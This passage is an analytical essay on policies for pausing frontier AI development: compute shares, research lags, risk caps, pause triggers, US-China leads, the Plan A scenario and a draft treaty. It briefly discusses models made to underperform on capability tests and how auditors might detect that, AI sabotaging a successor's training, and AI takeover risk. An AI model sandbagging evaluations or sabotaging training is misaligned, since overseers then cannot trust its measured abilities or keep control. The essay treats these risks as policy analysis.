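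The group estimated the effect by modeling a rule that starts when AI reaches AC. It assumed that 5% of compute would be left for improving capabilities, and that safety research would contribute as much progress as another 5%. Most of the extra time came at lower levels of capability, where it is least useful, because slowing every stage by the same factor adds more time to the longer, earlier stages. For example, if the first half of takeoff would take twelve months and the second half three, a rule that makes everything take three times as long adds 24 months to the first half and only six to the second.

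The third proposal would bar companies from using a model in AI research until it is nine months old. In the group's model, this lag allows faster progress than the minimum shares do at first, and slower progress later. If progress became four times as fast, a nine-month-old model would be as far behind as a three-year-old model is at the old rate. The public would normally get a model before the company used it for research, and the lag would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage the training of its successor. To enforce the lag, auditors would have to judge which activities count as AI research. Exceptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but companies could abuse them, and the group would drop them if they became too complicated. The rule would also have to define when training is finished, or a company could keep updating an "old" model.

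The fourth proposal would cap risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would limit the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's example, going from AC to TED-AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, it gets an average limit of roughly 1% a month for each.

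The figure is easy to check. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, and the chance that at least one ends in disaster is:

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

At full speed, a total risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month. A fixed monthly cap doesn't limit the total, because risk accumulates for as long as takeoff lasts. If the rule slowed takeoff from 18 months to 30 and each company stayed exactly at its limit, the total risk would be about 60%. A cap therefore has to fall as takeoff gets longer, or be combined with a limit on total risk.

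The group calls 1% "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Even so, companies might find a 1% limit very hard to meet, because they would need to plan for events such as a training run producing a much more capable model than expected.

In principle, a risk cap is the best of the four, because companies could satisfy it by becoming safer instead of slower. For example, they could choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model that they catch misbehaving. But a risk cap is also the easiest to corrupt. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that either judgment was biased. Assessors would also have to estimate risk numerically, which the best existing reviews, such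 as METR's review of industry risk, do not attempt. Governments can audit shares of compute much sooner.

Officials could adjust any of these rules as measured capability rises, which would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs that it trained models to underperform.

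The forecasters are confident that a government should pace development aggressively once AI reaches roughly AC, but they disagree about whether to start now. AC would make a poor trigger by itself because it depends on which of two hypothetical losses a company would prefer, which nobody can observe. By the time people agreed that AI had reached AC, it might already have passed more dangerous milestones. All the forecasters support a moderate trial now, which would give auditors practice before anyone relies on them.

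### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger set too low will start needless pauses, and one set too high will miss some that are needed. Avoiding both errors is hard. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had increased 1.9-fold, just below the threshold of 2, but Bot Mutiny reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that evidence alone, the chance that the true pace had doubled was close to one half.

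Suppose AI progress is safe at 1.5 times the old pace and dangerous at 2.5 times, with a 20% chance that it is at the dangerous pace. Suppose also that a measurement is about as uncertain as METR's and that a needless pause does 1 unit of harm. The last three columns give the average harm from needless pauses and missed alarms together, depending on how much harm a missed alarm does.

| Pause if the measured pace exceeds | False alarm, if safe | Missed alarm, if dangerous | Harm if a miss costs 1 | Harm if a miss costs 9 | Harm if a miss costs 99 |
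|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 22% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 times | 4% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.3 times | 0.4% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.55 | 6.0 |

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, a trigger of 2 is best. If a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, triggers of 1.7 and 2 are about equally good, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1.7 is far better. People who expect a missed alarm to be catastrophic should therefore want a trigger well below the level they consider dangerous, even though it will often cause false alarms.

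Using more than one trigger can make false alarms less disruptive. A two-week halt that ends unless further tests confirm the danger is much less disruptive than a year-long pause, so a government might set a low trigger for the halt and a higher one for the pause. Anthropic's policy mentions the possibility of earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences but does not set any for automated research. Such thresholds would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when the company's estimate was just under 2 and its policy made no distinction between 1.97 and 1.2.

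The next test may correct a missed alarm, but with the four-month doubling and three-month tests of the earlier example, the measure will have risen by another 70% by then. False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. If a government halts development several times and finds nothing, companies and voters will press it to raise or abolish the trigger, possibly just before the trigger is needed.

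### Ending a pause

The condition that starts a pause usually can't also determine when it ends. A pause triggered by a level of capability would last forever, because pausing stops capability from rising but doesn't lower it. If the trigger is the pace of progress, a successful pause would end at once, because it brings the pace to zero. The end has to depend on something else, such as a date or evidence that companies have made development safer.

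A fixed term is simple and makes a pause easier to accept, because everyone knows how long it will last. But companies can wait it out, and the pause ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Ending the pause only when a condition is met gives companies a reason to do the safety work, since doing it lets them resume. But someone has to verify the condition, and it's possible that nobody knows how to meet it. Promised safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous uses, which the company had not noticed earlier. A rule for resuming should therefore require tests of the safeguards, not only a company's statement that it has installed them.

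Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. As he uses the words, development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He told Wiblin that humanity has not yet established that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimate authority to create it.

The difference matters most when institutions are slow or deadlocked. Suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of reaching a decision about AI in any given year. There is then a 70% chance that a year will pass without a decision, in which case a one-year pause would expire and development would resume, while a moratorium would stay in force. The better default depends on whether it would be worse to resume development by mistake or to prolong the ban by mistake. For superintelligence, where an error might be irreversible, Ord's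 default of continuing the ban is safer. That default is harder to justify for a broad halt to frontier training, which would also block many systems that pose little danger.

Ord holds this view even though he doesn't expect superintelligence soon. He thinks AI research that improves itself will probably not cause an explosion in capability, and his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038. But he can't rule out such AI arriving within nine months. A moratorium appeals to someone this uncertain about timing because it doesn't require a guess about how long the work will take.

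He accepts that the ban could backfire by provoking a backlash, or by leaving many companies and countries just below the forbidden level, with growing stocks of chips and ready to race as soon as it ended. It could also become easier to maintain over time, as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its repeal. Nobody has tried such a ban on AI, so there is little evidence about which would happen.

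The chips that companies accumulate during a long halt are a problem. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's model, it would have 16 times as much after two years. If the company used it all at once to train a model, that model could be far more capable than any system researchers had studied. The rules for resuming could prevent this by limiting each new model to a fixed increase, say fourfold in effective compute, and requiring a full assessment before the next. The 16-fold increase would then take at least two steps, and more if algorithms had also improved. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it held back its largest training run and started with smaller ones. A government could also slow the accumulation of chips, and Ord suggests restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Those companies are in several countries, so governments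 would have to agree on the restriction and have a way to verify it.

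## Rival countries and companies

If a rival catches up before a pause has achieved its purpose, the rival can build the same dangerous system anyway, perhaps with less care. Anyone planning a pause therefore has to forecast how far ahead the leader will be, as well as when the dangerous capability will arrive.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and pauses for twelve. If the rival keeps its old speed, it catches up after nine months and is three months ahead when the pause ends. With L as the lead in months, P as the length of the pause, and r as the rival's speed during the pause compared with its speed before:

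lead afterward = L − r × P

The rival may slow down during the pause, however, because followers learn from leaders. They can train on the answers of a leader's models, use its published methods or steal its secrets. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies an r between one third and two thirds. If r is one half, the rival in the example needs 18 months to catch up, and the leader is still three months ahead after its 12-month pause.

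A halt would probably slow the rival gradually, because on the first day it would still have nine months of the leader's work to copy. Suppose half the rival's initial speed comes from copying, and that this contribution shrinks in proportion as the gap closes. The rival then slows from full speed to half speed and catches up after 12.5 months.

| Rival's speed during the pause | Time to catch up | Leader's lead after 12 months | Longest pause that preserves a 3-month lead |
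|---|---|---|---|
| 125% of its old speed | 7.2 months | 6 months behind | 4.8 months |
| Unchanged | 9 months | 3 months behind | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months | None | 8 months |
| Falls from 100% to 50% as the gap closes | 12.5 months | About a week | 7.3 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 3 months ahead | 12 months |

The last column matters because a leader will want some margin and will need time to notice how close the rival is and to restart. If noticing and restarting take two months, a leader facing a rival at unchanged speed has only four months before it must decide to resume.

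A country's lead in AI depends heavily on security. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their work, so racing to superhuman AI might give China the same AI soon afterward. Pausing while fixing security could leave the United States further ahead when a lead matters most.

The leading American companies are at most a couple of months apart, so if one paused alone, its rivals would catch up within weeks. A country could pause for longer before losing its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

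### The American lead in late 2026

Most measurements of the lead compare the best proprietary models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which now come mainly from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a public proprietary model had matched the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

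A single measurement can therefore mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index when Moonshot first offered it in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Averages are more informative. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. On hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

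The real lead may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and American computing capacity at about seven times China's. A planner could reasonably use six months as a median and three to ten as a likely range. With that median, a six-month pause would have about an even chance of outlasting the lead if China kept progressing at the same speed.

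Forecasting how the lead will change is harder than measuring it. In *Prediction*, Dborin studied the same kind of gap and predicted that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026, the same day Raschka measured a three-month lag.

Two American measures may be widening the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to distill their models, which means training another model on their answers. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases,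 instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing.

If Moonshot's models still came out 64 days behind, its average lag between releases would rise from about five months to eight. China's overall lag would rise less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between. The sources may also have exaggerated, since a company hurt by a rule has reason to emphasize the damage.

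Sources disagree about how much China depends on copying US models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project, researchers turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for a model made by Alibaba. A US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. An American pause would slow China considerably if the official is right, but less if the other two are, in which case r is closer to 1.

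Chip controls may also help less over time. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports experts' view that the controls restrict China's access to advanced chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. A pause in 2027 might benefit from the longer lead the controls provide, but an agreement meant to last a decade has to work even if China can make the chips itself.

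### Racing or making an agreement

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known argument that short timelines call for racing. It argues that if superintelligence is only a few years away and gives its owner a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months could determine whether democracies or dictatorships shape the future. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to keep algorithms secret, build computing clusters at home, and start a government AI project. He also thought a large lead would improve safety, because a country that is far ahead can use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. He doubted that a treaty would hold, since any country that broke it could reach superintelligence before the others responded.

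Many supporters of an agreement accept similar dates. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, so the country that builds it first would lose control of it and endanger everyone. They also think six months is far too short to solve the problem, so America's lead gives it little time for caution.

These arguments make different assumptions about how likely a racing country is to keep control of its AI, how much worse a rival's victory would be than a shared success, and whether an agreement would hold. Suppose an American official values a controlled American superintelligence at 100, one shared with China at 70, a Chinese one at 30, and loss of control at 0. Suppose also that America has an 80% chance of finishing first in a race now, but a 50% chance if an agreement fails, because China will have caught up by then.

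| Risk of losing control in a race | The same risk under an agreement that holds | Value of racing | Value if the agreement holds | Value if it fails | Chance of holding needed to justify an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 21.5 | 59.5 | 16.3 | 12% |
| 40% | 10% | 51.6 | 63.0 | 39.0 | 53% |
| 10% | 2% | 77.4 | 68.6 | 58.5 | Racing is always better |

The table does not include dates. Even if two people both expect superintelligence in 2028, the one who thinks alignment is hard should accept a very fragile agreement, and the one who thinks it is easy should reject even a reliable one.

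The timing of AI progress affects whether an agreement is possible. Preparing the technology to inspect data centers would take one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AI Futures Project thinks that if countries needed a halt before then, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. Work on inspection tools is therefore more urgent if timelines are short.

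### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario that proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did not agree to slow down. The American government makes good decisions by assumption, while every other government pursues its own interests and cheats if that would benefit it.

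The agreement has to work without trust, so the two countries begin by tracking chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that new chips go to licensed customers. The countries trace existing chips through sales records and the large power use of data centers, and the group estimates that they could find 98.5% of these. The chips then go to licensed data centers, where each country can monitor the other's activity. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data center at 0.1% to 1%.

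Companies then have to publish their AI research, sharing "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios, so that outsiders can check their work. Each country regulates its own companies, and both raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of TED-AI. For several years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centers while other AIs and people watch for sabotage. Superintelligence follows only once researchers are confident that they can align it.

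The plan also has to prevent a sudden race if the agreement collapses, because both countries would have far more chips by then. Each country therefore builds its new data centers where the other could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival take them.

Astral Codex Ten explains why the group doesn't recommend waiting much longer than a decade. Agreements weaken over time, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia did. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might secretly achieve an intelligence explosion after a little over ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also let smaller, harder-to-find groups build dangerous AI.

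Even with this slowdown, change would feel very fast. In the story, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The authors think there is a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

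### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan describes how each country could cripple the other's economy but not how they would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. The critic doubts that any government would agree to be so vulnerable without clearer rules. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project was dangerous.

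An author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be true once the agreement exists, but it doesn't address the critic's doubt that governments would sign it.

The critic also questions whether China would want an agreement. China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity production, and its leaders may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. The author conceded that this would weaken the plan considerably, but added that the United States would become more interested in an agreement if China caught up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are what the United States would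 least want to give, and that verification can't resolve this conflict. The best moment for a deal may be when each country seriously fears falling behind, but both are less likely to have that fear if forecasts agree about who will win.

A third complaint is about privacy. Monitors would have physical access to the computers that run nearly all AI, at a time when most of the economy depends on it. The plan limits fully private consumer use to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a millionth of the limit for use that isn't fully private. The author replied that the plan could work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a long halt.

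Others think the plan does too little to stop someone from discovering a far more efficient algorithm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than four years, 1.5% of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. The secret project would still have to get from today's AI to superintelligence, but the group's estimate that this would take more than a decade also depends on slowing algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project replied, in the discussion of its announcement, that the plan includes significant attempts to slow that progress. Its members were reluctant to ban researchers from sharing ideas, because the public would then find it harder to judge AI's risks. They said that a long halt, which they call Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

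### A treaty for a longer halt

The MIRI draft treaty would impose such a halt. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which is less than DeepSeek used to train R1, a leading model of early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still make specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

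The treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Without that ban, the threefold yearly gain would make the limits on computing power ineffective. After about 4.2 years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce what a 10^24 FLOP run produces today. To enforce the ban, governments would protect whistleblowers and interview the relevant researchers, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

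| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of superintelligence without a deal | 2030 in the story | Unknown, perhaps soon |
| Length of the delay | About a decade | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Frontier training | Continues under a rising limit | Stops |
| AI research | Companies publish it | Governments restrict it |
| Who solves alignment | Mainly AI at the level of top experts | Mainly people, with more time |

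The treaty sets a limit low enough to work under many timelines, on the assumption that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Plan A requires better forecasts, because countries have to know how far they can raise the limit before AI becomes too dangerous to contain. Scher and colleagues doubt that this approach can work, because early AIs that do research may not be trustworthy enough to help with alignment, and more capable ones would be more dangerous.

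Both proposals depend on finding nearly all the world's chips. Checking that no large training run is happening is simpler than checking that a permitted one is safe, which favors the treaty. But a ban on research also has to cover ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips. Plan A avoids that problem by making research public, though this also gives any secret project the latest methods.

The treaty also depends on governments acting early. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that it would be sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once developers had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research suggests that developers are close to this point,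 if they haven't already passed it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of AI progress can change the outcome they predict, because governments and companies may act on them. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in three years without intervention, and a government will impose a ten-year pause if a trusted forecaster predicts arrival in less than five years. If the forecaster publishes three years, the pause delays arrival to 13 years. If the forecaster publishes 13, the government does nothing and superintelligence arrives in three. No single published date can come true, but the forecaster can still give a correct forecast by publishing both dates, three years without a pause and 13 with one.

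Most of the timelines in this debate are forecasts of what would happen without a pause. If governments followed Plan A, superintelligence would not arrive in 2030, and even an accurate forecast would look like a false alarm.

A forecast can also help to make itself true. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed superintelligence would come with or without him. If enough people reason this way, their belief brings the date forward. Suppose competitors invest more when the date looks closer, so that the actual wait is 1.5 years plus half the published wait. A forecast of five years then leads to arrival in four, while a forecast of three years leads to arrival in three and looks accurate even though it helped to cause the result. A government that publishes an alarming date without a plan for an agreement may therefore speed up the race.

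Nobody has measured how large either effect is in AI. *AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance, but that doesn't show that it slowed or sped up AI development.

### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

Forecasters can keep their record meaningful by separating the technology from the politics before anyone acts. Suppose one gives a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 without a pause, a 10% chance with a pause that starts in January, and a 20% chance that the pause happens. Overall, that is a 50% chance of SAR. If the pause happens and SAR doesn't arrive, the Brier scores are:

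- 0.25 for the overall forecast of SAR
- 0.01 for the forecast of SAR with a pause
- 0.64 for the forecast that the pause would happen

The forecaster was right about AI under a pause but badly wrong about politics. The 60% forecast can't be scored because nobody could observe what would have happened without the pause.

Scoring forecasts only in cases without a pause can bias the results, because governments are more likely to intervene when AI looks dangerous. Suppose AI development is fast in half of all possible futures and slow in the other half, and governments pause it in 80% of the fast ones and none of the slow ones. Only 17% of the futures without a pause are fast, so a forecaster who correctly gave a 50% chance of fast development would seem to have overestimated it.

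People scoring a forecast interrupted by a pause have better evidence if they also check its predictions for the period before the pause, such as benchmark scores and coding uplift. They can look at developers who didn't pause, or exclude the paused time, so that a 24-month forecast comes due after 24 months of unrestricted development. Excluding the paused time requires some correction, since chips may accumulate during the pause and speed up progress afterward. A forecast stated as a level of effective compute needs less correction, because people can test it whenever companies reach that level.

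Forecasters also shouldn't be able to excuse every mistake by saying that people acted on the forecast. They should specify in advance which actions would count as a response and roughly how much delay each would cause. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted a few weeks at one company, so they could explain a forecast that was a few weeks too early, but not one that was two years too early.
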